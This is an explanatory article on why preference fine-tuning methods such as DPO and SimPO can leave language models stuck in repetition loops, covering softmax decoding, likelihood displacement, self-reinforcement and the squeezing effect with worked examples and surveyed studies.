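# Why preference fine-tuning can leave language models repeating themselves

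## How models generate text, learn from preferences and fall into loops

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sometimes it repeats the same token or phrase until it reaches an output limit. This is usually called a repetition loop, though engineers often call it a "doom loop". Any language model can fall into one, but some models start to loop after preference fine-tuning, a stage of training that uses comparisons between answers to make a model favour the better kind. It is not obvious why training meant to improve answers would cause this.

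An early example appears in the appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced one of the most popular methods of preference fine-tuning. As a simple baseline for their method, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to raise the probability of preferred summaries and lower the probability of dispreferred ones, with no limit on either change. Given a Reddit post about a girl who had not answered a man's texts, the model wrote "girl" and then little except the word "when", over and over. The researchers attributed this to the lack of a limit on lowering the probability of dispreferred summaries.

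A loop uses up the whole output budget, and when the model works as an agent, a single looping call can stall the entire task, as *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, points out. Loops also prevent a model from giving answers it could have reached. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a 2026 post from Liquid AI, a developer of small models, describes a repair that cut the share of looping answers from 10.2% to 1.4%. All benchmark scores rose, although the repair taught the model nothing new about mathematics or code. A loop may also be the first visible sign that training has gone wrong. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-2 model to rank answers about driving. The model put the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but nearly every text it generated degenerated into one repeated token.

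### Choosing the next token

At each step the network turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers $h$. A matrix $W$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, converts that state into one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad z = Wh$$

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities always sum to one, so when one token's probability falls, the total probability of the others must rise. Much of the disagreement about loops is over which tokens gain probability.

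Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens, with logits 3, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given text always leads to the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit before softmax is applied. At a temperature of 0.5 the leading token rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 63%. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to zero. Low temperatures make loops more common, but the "when when when" summary was sampled at temperature 1.0, so low temperatures cannot be the only cause.

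Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, to avoid nonsense from the long tail of the vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps a token if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than p, and min-p keeps it if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. With p at 0.9, top-p keeps the first two tokens in the example and drops the third. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) point out that once the leading token reaches 90%, top-p at this setting removes every alternative, so a nearly certain token becomes certain. If that token continues a loop, the sampler cannot leave the loop at that position.

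The vocabulary also includes an end token, which gets a probability at every step like every other token. The answer ends when the decoder picks it. If the decoder never does, the text continues until it reaches the output limit.

### Training on examples and on pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model learns to imitate example answers by minimising their negative log-probability, summed over the tokens of the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

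$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. Training on each example raises the probability of its answer, but no term specifically lowers the probability of a bad answer.

Preference fine-tuning adds the bad answer. Each training item holds a prompt, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The data are on-policy if the model itself wrote both responses and a person or another model then judged them. They are off-policy if the responses come from somewhere else. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the log-ratio of a response, which compares its probability under the model with its probability under a reference model:

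$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss for each pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y^+) - \beta\, r(y^-)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model, so each log-ratio measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since preference training began. Multiplying each log-ratio by the constant β, 0.1 by default in the original paper, gives a score, and the difference between the two scores is the margin. The logistic function σ converts the margin to a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the chosen response would be preferred to the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is small when the probability is close to 1.

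Suppose both responses in a pair are 100 tokens long and start with a log-probability of −100. The model and its reference are identical at the start, so the margin is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then moves the chosen response to −95 and the rejected one to −105, the log-ratios are +5 and −5. These differ by 10, so the margin is 1, σ gives 0.73 and the loss drops to 0.31.

The gradient of this loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27, ignoring the factor β. The baseline that wrote "when when when" is roughly DPO without this weight, and Rafailov and colleagues take its failure as evidence that the weighting is important.

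SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed as a simpler alternative, drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a target that the margin must exceed. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. SimPO's β is far larger than DPO's because it multiplies an average instead of a sum. When they removed the division by length, the model produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one of their setups.

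### How both log-probabilities can fall

Both losses depend on a difference, which can grow even when both of its terms fall. Suppose training moves the same pair to −110 for the chosen response and −130 for the rejected one. The table gives the losses for all three states, with β = 0.1 for DPO, and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO.

| State of the pair | Chosen | Rejected | DPO margin | DPO loss | SimPO loss |
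|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −95 | −105 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Both down | −110 | −130 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

The last row is the best under either loss, although the chosen response is about 22,000 times less probable than before training. Its log-probability has fallen by ten nats (the unit of natural-log probability), and a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. Someone who watched only the loss and the margin would conclude that training was going well.

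Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The arithmetic shows only that the loss permits such a fall. It happens in practice because the same network computes the probabilities of both responses, which are often similar, so training that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. Their analysis predicts a larger drop when the model's internal representations of the two responses are more alike.

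Displacement can be harmless. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. The responses that became notably more likely were variants such as lower-case "yes", so a user would hardly have seen a difference. Displacement can also do real damage. Training a smaller model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes", which is a wrong answer but still only one word long.

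### Counting repetition

The repeated 4-gram rate measures repetition inside one text. A 4-gram is any run of four consecutive tokens, and the rate is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct 4-grams}}{\text{total number of 4-grams}}$$

A text that repeats the token "when" 103 times has 100 4-grams but only one distinct one, so it scores 0.99. A 12-token sentence repeated 20 times scores about 0.95. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), human text scored 0.006, and text generated by an ordinarily trained model with greedy decoding scored 0.442.

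The loop rate is the share of answers in which a detector finds a loop, but there is no standard detector. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a reasoning model's answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. Liquid AI requires only four repeats over at least 60 characters. The rate also depends on the prompts. Chen and Wang found that, under default decoding settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of their prose prompts and on 21% of prompts for structured output. A loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the detector, prompts and decoding settings, and comparing rates across papers is risky.

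An answer can also reach the output limit without being in a loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) has a separate category for answers in which the model was still correcting itself at the limit but had not locked into verbatim repetition.

People also use "repetition" to describe a model overusing stock words or phrases across answers, such as "delve", or losing variety, so that it gives nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same question. Either problem can get worse while every answer reads normally and has a repeated 4-gram rate close to zero. Evidence that preference training narrows a model's range of answers is therefore not evidence that it causes loops.

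### From a falling probability to a loop

Evidence of likelihood displacement is not evidence of looping either. Li and colleagues call displacement "in isolation, not pathological", and the "Yes" experiment supports this. For a loop to form, the lost probability has to move to a token or phrase that the model then keeps generating, at one position after another, instead of the end token. Researchers have offered four explanations of how this happens.

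1. Loops are built into language models. Each repetition of a span makes the next one more probable, so preference training may only need to tip a model into a trap that already existed.
2. Pushing down an answer that was already improbable moves probability onto the model's favourite token, and Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that this might leave the model repeating phrases.
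3. Training lowers the probability of the end token, so the model keeps writing after the answer is complete and eventually repeats itself.
4. Training adds nearly the same shift to the final hidden state at every position, for chosen and rejected responses alike, until one token outscores the rest almost everywhere. This is the account that Li and colleagues give.

More than one of these mechanisms could be at work in the same model, but they predict different repeated text. If probability moves to the outputs that were already most likely, the loop should contain text that the original model tended to produce, whereas a shared shift in the hidden state can raise the probability of a token that the original model almost never used.

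## First explanation: loops are built into language models

Language models looped before preference fine-tuning was common, and models trained without it still loop. If the tendency to loop is built into every model, preference fine-tuning can only change how often a model starts looping and how easily it stops.

### Loops without any preference training

The standard demonstration uses GPT-2 Large, a model that OpenAI trained only to predict web text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had it continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row.

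| Decoding method | Repetitive continuations |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| Top-k (k = 40), temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-p (p = 0.95) | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

Language models assign very high probability to repetitive text, so the repetition in greedy decoding is not caused by a poor search for probable text. Beam search follows several candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds. Its output still repeats, and the model gives that output a far higher probability per token than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text scores lower because people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep using words that are hard to predict.

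The table also shows that plain sampling repeats least. Top-k and top-p, which discard unlikely tokens, repeat slightly more, so discarding those tokens is not what prevents loops.

### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rises each time it appears. If a model reads "I love oranges. I love", for example, this self-reinforcement would make "oranges" more probable than it was after the first "I love". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences copied up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

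After one earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than they had been the first time, even in the random strings. The average probability rose with further copies and then levelled off. With more copies, the repeated token was also more often the model's top choice, which is the token greedy decoding picks.

Sentences with a higher initial probability reinforced themselves more strongly. When the researchers split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the likelier groups reached higher probabilities after repetition. Part of the reason may be that a likelier token needs a smaller increase in its odds to reach a high probability. Its odds must rise about 14-fold to bring it from a probability of 0.4 to 0.9, but about 890-fold to bring it from 0.01 to 0.9. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same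 words earlier, but they leave the deeper cause open. Greedy decoding picks likely tokens, so it produces the kind of sentence that reinforces itself most.

A model might never write the first few copies that researchers feed it by hand, so Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, looked for the effect while GPT-2 XL was generating freely. They counted how often a 4-gram recurred with a higher average probability than at its earlier occurrence. The rate was 37.8% under greedy decoding and 1.7% under top-p sampling. They wrote that it was still a conjecture whether larger models behave the same way.

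Later work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, supports the conjecture. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that when a 14-billion-parameter model entered a loop, its uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. They attribute this to attention, the part of the network that weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one. In their model, attention falls mostly on the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so once the recent text is all repetition, the model has little else to base its predictions on.

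### How hard it is to leave a loop

Suppose a model has fallen into repeating a span of 20 tokens, and each token of the span has probability $p$ when its turn comes. If any other token breaks the loop, the chance of one more full repetition is $p^{20}$. Small differences in $p$ matter a great deal:

| Probability of each token | One more repetition | Average number of further repetitions | One more repetition at temperature 0.5 |
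|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 4.5 | 99.8% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 49.5 | 99.998% |

The last column assumes that each token has only one rival. At temperature 0.5, softmax squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so 0.9 against 0.1 becomes

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.988$$

Raising this to the 20th power gives 78%, so a loop that would almost certainly have broken at temperature 1 usually continues. At temperature 2, the same token's probability falls to 0.75, and the chance of another repetition is only 0.3%. The calculation holds $p$ fixed, but self-reinforcement raises it with each pass, so a real loop is harder to leave than the table suggests.

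Preference training could also make repetition more likely just by strengthening a tendency the model already has. Raising a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 takes an increase of only 2.4 in the gap between its logit and the competing token's. If training did that at every position in the span, the chance of another repetition would rise from 12% to 82%.

### Where the tendency comes from

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, trace loops to language itself. They begin with a Markov chain, a simplified model in which the next word depends only on the current one. A matrix $B$ holds the probability of moving from each word to each other word, leaving out the end token. Their measure of repetition is

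$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. Each entry is the probability of being back at the starting word after $2k$ steps, enough to go round a $k$-word loop twice. There are $n$ words, and on average $\zeta n$ of them can follow a given word. Dividing by powers of $\zeta n$ spreads the probability over the possible paths.

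If a vocabulary has two words and greedy decoding always leads from each to the other, $\zeta n$ is 1, every term of the sum equals 2, and $R$ is infinite. If each word is instead equally likely to be followed by itself or the other, $R$ is 1. Adding a 20% chance of ending the text at each step lowers $R$ to about 0.47. Repetition falls when more words can follow each word and when the end token is more likely.

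Fu and colleagues attribute much of the repetition to "high inflow" words, which are likely to follow many different words. Text keeps returning to such a word, and each return can restart the same loop. When they merged common pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary entries, repetition fell.

Xu and colleagues object that a Markov chain cannot represent self-reinforcement. In the chain, the probability of the next word is the same whether a phrase has appeared once or fifty times. Fu and colleagues extend their result to general models, but only if those models depart from the chain by small random amounts that average out to zero. Self-reinforcement violates that assumption because it consistently shifts the probabilities in one direction. The Markov analysis therefore explains how a text first returns to a word better than it explains why the text then stays in the loop.

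Repetition in the training data may explain more of the looping. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between looping and the amount of repetition in the training text. When they randomly blocked attention to repeated words during training, looping fell sharply. They argue that earlier remedies, including those for high-inflow words and self-reinforcement, worked because they penalised repetition in the training data.

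Very little repetition in the training data can be enough to make a network increasingly likely to continue a loop. Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on a graph puzzle and measured how likely they were to repeat a loop. With ordinary training data, this probability stayed roughly constant as the loop continued. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability climbed towards 1. So networks don't inevitably become more confident with each repetition, but they can learn to from a handful of looping examples, which any large collection of web text probably contains.

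### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models loop far more than most recent chat models, so they are useful for studying how loops start. Pipis and colleagues ran several on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Among Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model, the bigger ones looped less, with rates under greedy decoding of 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion.

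The student model OpenThinker3-1.5B learned by imitating the reasoning of a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. The student looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the hardest and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

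Their graph puzzle shows how an error in learning can turn into a loop. A start node connects to a central node with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right branch at the centre is hard to learn, and a network that hasn't learned which one is correct spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14. Going back to the start is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3, so it becomes the most probable move, and greedy decoding chooses it every time.

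Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, behaved much as this account predicts. With branches four steps long, greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When Pipis and colleagues shortened the branches to two steps, the correct one became easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared. Raising the temperature broke up loops with four-step branches but did not teach the network the right branch. In a variant where the training walks sometimes took wrong branches, answers at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

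Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, all five branches were equally good choices, but the trained network gave one or two a slightly higher probability. The most likely branch was the same on 80% of successive visits to the centre, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same wrong branch. Self-reinforcement cannot fully explain this, because the second most likely branch also stayed the same on 60% of successive visits, even though greedy decoding never picks it.

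In real reasoning models, ideas start repeating before words do. Duan and colleagues represented each sentence by its average final hidden state and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters of similar meaning. In the loop they plot, the model began cycling through the same clusters, making the same points in different words, well before it repeated any sentence exactly. Pipis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept working out, in slightly different words, that the letters in a pair go in alphabetical order, and eventually repeated one statement endlessly.

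The two groups seem to disagree about whether larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues tested models on 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. They report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation (training one model on another's output). Yet in the Qwen family, which both groups tested, their loop rates also fall with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. In another family, Qwen3, the rate stays close to 30% at every size. Larger size probably reduces looping in some families but not in all.

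### What a built-in trap leaves unexplained

There is strong evidence that preference training isn't needed to explain why a loop continues once it has begun. Models without preference training also loop, and repeating even a random string makes a model more likely to repeat it again. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that even frontier models still sometimes fall into repetition in products such as Cursor, a code editor.

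But a model may start to loop only after its preference stage, with the same prompts and decoding settings, and a built-in tendency to loop doesn't by itself explain that timing. Rafailov and colleagues sampled the "when when when" summary at temperature 1.0, a setting at which GPT-2 Large ended in repetition only 0.22% of the time. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks differ, but it makes it hard to believe that an ordinary loop appeared by chance. Training must have changed the probabilities enough to make a loop likely.

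Further training can make loops more or less common, and the direction can depend on the kind of loop. Duan and colleagues tested their open models under one decoding setting and counted loops of sentences separately from loops of digits. Sentence loops rose from 1.7% in the base version of Qwen3-8B to 10.4% in the reasoning version. In Gemma-2-27B, instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) cut sentence loops from 2.1% to zero but raised digit loops from 13.5% to 25%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a preference stage.

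Training can also make loops rare. Ginart and colleagues observe that recent frontier chat models largely avoid them, even under greedy decoding, and attribute this to better training. Holtzman and colleagues had doubted that larger models trained to predict the next word would solve the problem, but chat models also receive a good deal of other training. A general tendency to loop is therefore a poor predictor of how often a particular model will loop.

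An experiment by Pipis and colleagues suggests a way to test how preference training contributes to loops. They cut off one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers just as its final loop was beginning, then had both the model and its teacher continue from there with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's five did, so the text alone was not enough to make a model loop. One could run the same test on versions of a model from before and after preference training, giving both the start of a loop that the later version wrote. If both continued the loop, preference training would mainly have made it easier to enter. If only the later version did, training would also have made it harder to leave.

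Even if loops are built into language models, preference training could make them more common if it acts like a lower temperature, making likely tokens even likelier. The model would then fall into self-reinforcing repetition more often at the same decoding settings. But self-reinforcement doesn't explain why preference training would move probability towards the likeliest tokens.

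## Second explanation: pushing answers down concentrates probability

Ren and Sutherland argue that preference training favours likely tokens because of the softmax. When training pushes down a token that was already improbable, most of the other tokens lose probability too, and the most likely token gains it. They call this the squeezing effect. It also appears in softmax regression, a simple classifier that computes one logit per class from fixed features, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to language.

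### One step on four tokens

Suppose training rejects token $r$ and takes one gradient step of size $s$ to lower its log-probability. The logits change as follows:

$$z_r \leftarrow z_r - s(1-p_r), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so a training step can lower it by reducing the logit or by increasing the denominator. The most likely tokens contribute most to the denominator, so their logits rise most. This widens the gap between the most likely token and the others, even though the preference data contains no comparison between them.

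The table shows two separate steps of size 1 on four tokens, both from the same starting point. The first rejects D, the least likely token, and the second rejects B.

| Token | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.696 | 0.792 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.086 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

When training rejects D, A's probability rises by 0.096. D loses only 0.015, so about 84% of A's gain comes from B and C, which training did not reject. When training rejects B, A gains twice as much, but about 85% of the gain comes from B. Rejecting an improbable token takes more probability from the other alternatives, even though the most likely token gains less in this example.

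The damage builds up over repeated steps. After five steps that reject D, A has a probability of 0.978, even though D started with only 0.02. The push on D's logit doesn't fade as D disappears, because $1-p_r$ approaches 1. Repeatedly rejecting B has the same effect. By the second step B is improbable, and 43% of A's further gain comes from C and D. These calculations keep the step size fixed, but in DPO the weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, which slows the process.

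### What the proof covers

Ren and Sutherland prove that in softmax regression, whatever the starting probabilities, the rejected class always loses probability and the most likely of the other classes always gains it. This happens because the update lowers only the rejected class's logit, and the logit of the most likely other class rises the most.

What happens to the remaining classes depends on the starting distribution. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with 50 classes:

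- If all classes are about equally likely, the probability lost by the rejected class spreads evenly over the others.
- If a few classes hold most of the probability and training rejects one of them, the other likely classes gain.
- If training instead rejects a class with a probability of about one in 100,000, only the favourite gains. Even the other strong candidates lose.

They say that, in general, likely classes tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, though this is not guaranteed. They also describe a trend for the favourite to gain more when the rejected class is less likely. The four-token example is an exception to this second trend, since A gained more when training rejected B than when it rejected a less likely token.

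The effect should be strong in language models because they usually put most of the probability on a few tokens. It should be especially strong with off-policy data, because a rejected response from another model or a person often contains tokens to which the model being trained gives low probability. The model's own samples contain fewer such tokens. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason why on-policy training often works better.

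Their proof leaves out the update on the chosen response, which can cancel the effect. Raising a token's probability changes the logits by the same rule with the signs reversed. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the terms that depend on $p$ cancel. The step then raises the chosen token's logit by $s$, lowers the rejected token's by $s$ and leaves the other logits unchanged. In the example, choosing C over D would reduce A's probability from 0.60 to about 0.50, the opposite of squeezing.

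This cancellation is exact at the first token where two responses differ. After that, the preceding texts differ, so the two pushes act on different hidden states. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing still dominates when those texts are dissimilar, but they leave the interaction to future work. Their proof also assumes that the features are fixed and only the output layer is trained, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the rest of the network too. The proof therefore shows how squeezing can happen, but experiments are needed to measure how much occurs in a language model.

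### Tracking probability during training

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 preference pairs from each of the Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response during training. These included the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, random English sentences and shuffled words.

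During SFT, the average log-probability of the chosen responses rose from about −130 to −90. During DPO, nearly every tracked response became less likely, including the chosen ones, which rose at first in some runs. Rejected responses lost probability faster than their paraphrases, and paraphrases of chosen responses lost it more slowly than paraphrases of rejected ones, as expected if training on a response also affects similar text. But unrelated sentences also became less likely, and their probability fell much faster than it had during SFT at a similar learning rate.

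We can't tell where the probability went from the falling log-probabilities of whole responses. A response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability below $10^{-56}$, so making it less likely frees almost none. The shifts that matter happen at individual positions, where a few tokens share most of the probability. Ren and Sutherland therefore fed the model each chosen response and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the training data). If the responses averaged 100 tokens, for example, the typical top token's probability would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53.

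This is strong evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland call the sequence of top choices a greedy response, but the model didn't generate it as continuous text. After each prediction, they supplied the next token of the chosen response, whichever token the model had ranked highest. They therefore measured predictions only along text that people had approved, and the results might differ on text the model generates itself.

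The sum also uses whichever token is most probable at the time, so it would rise just as much if training made a different token the most probable. A rise therefore doesn't show that the probability went to the original top token. This matters because Li and colleagues found cases where probability collapsed onto tokens that had typically started 17 to 39 nats below the model's most probable ones.

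A second experiment fits the theory more specifically. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT for zero, one or ten epochs before DPO. The longer SFT had lasted, the faster the tracked responses lost probability once DPO began. They explain that longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, both of which should strengthen squeezing.

### How widely the effect appears

Other researchers have found the same pattern, but its size varies widely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated the experiment with Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9, rejected responses by 26.35, and responses unrelated to the pair by 27.55. It raised the log-probability of the model's top choices by 5.85.

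The changes were much smaller in their other models. On the same dataset, chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that squeezing depends on both the model and the data, and that model size alone doesn't determine it. But LLaMA-7B's rejected responses fell by only 0.88 on Anthropic-HH, so the result doesn't show that this model would resist squeezing if training pushed them down harder.

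Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in models that write programs in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,500 examples, with 500 probes, using preferences for correct code and for efficient code. Under DPO, all the responses they tracked became less likely, while the model's most likely outputs became even more likely. They point out that this concentration could help when the model's most likely program is faster than the preferred example.

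Yin and colleagues also show with a small example that DPO can favour an answer outside the training pair. Three answers start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss can reach zero with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, where the third answer has gained the most. The example shows only that the loss permits this outcome. If training adjusted just these three logits, the cancellation described above would apply, and a first step of size 1 would cut the third answer's probability from 0.5 to about 0.36. For the third answer to gain the most, the pushes must also interact through the rest of the network or through other training examples.

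A single update may produce little visible squeezing. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one gradient step on one pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Similar responses also became more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed in probability. This is compatible with Ren and Sutherland's results, because the effects they measured accumulated over thousands of pairs and several epochs.

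Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that DPO's weighting often weakens the push too late to prevent squeezing. They study vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and whose training data often contain rejected answers that are obviously wrong. Such an answer can already be improbable while the logistic function σ in the DPO loss is between 0.8 and 0.99, which leaves the push at 20% to 1% of its maximum. That can still move probability towards the favourite.

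Zhang and colleagues found indirect support for this by testing a method that pushes improbable rejected answers down less strongly. On the COCO captioning benchmark, the method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO. Better captions are consistent with less squeezing, but they don't show where the probability went.

The most detailed mathematical account since Ren and Sutherland's comes from Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. They describe squeezing in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move in a particular direction. They follow the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities and a target that puts all the probability on one token. For small steps, the part of the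 residual along a direction with curvature λ changes by a factor of about

$$1 - s\lambda \;\text{ when training pulls the token up}, \qquad 1 + s\lambda \;\text{ when it pushes the token down}$$

Pushing a token's probability up therefore shrinks the residual, while pushing it down makes the residual grow, fastest in the direction of highest curvature. In the four-token example, that direction raises A's probability mainly by lowering B's, so rejecting D can reduce B's probability by more than D's in absolute terms.

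Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a three-class model. They trained it to predict class 0, then pushed class 1 down. Class 2 also lost probability, and only class 0 gained. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, an optimiser designed to counteract the growth along high-curvature directions also stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability. This is useful evidence that the mechanism operates in real language models. The theory provides less independent support, because it describes the same process as Ren and Sutherland in finer detail. It uses their simplified setting, and softmax curvature depends only on the current probabilities.

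Squeezing is only one possible cause of likelihood displacement, though Luo and colleagues treat the two as the same thing. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several other proposed causes, including similar response pairs, the initial SFT model and limited model capacity.

The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training raises or lowers their probability according to a reward. *SPS* (2026) describes how penalising improbable tokens concentrates probability on the dominant ones and reduces the variety of answers. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) also finds that these penalties narrow the distribution. But restricting the penalties in a 3-billion-parameter model widened the distribution and made training collapse. Training can therefore fail without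 concentrating probability, and some pressure on improbable tokens may be useful.

### From concentrated probability to repeated text

Ren and Sutherland write that squeezing "might make the model keep generating repeated phrases", but they don't report how often their models repeated themselves. They cite Holtzman and colleagues, who found such repetition in GPT-2 without any preference training, so that evidence can't show that DPO causes it.

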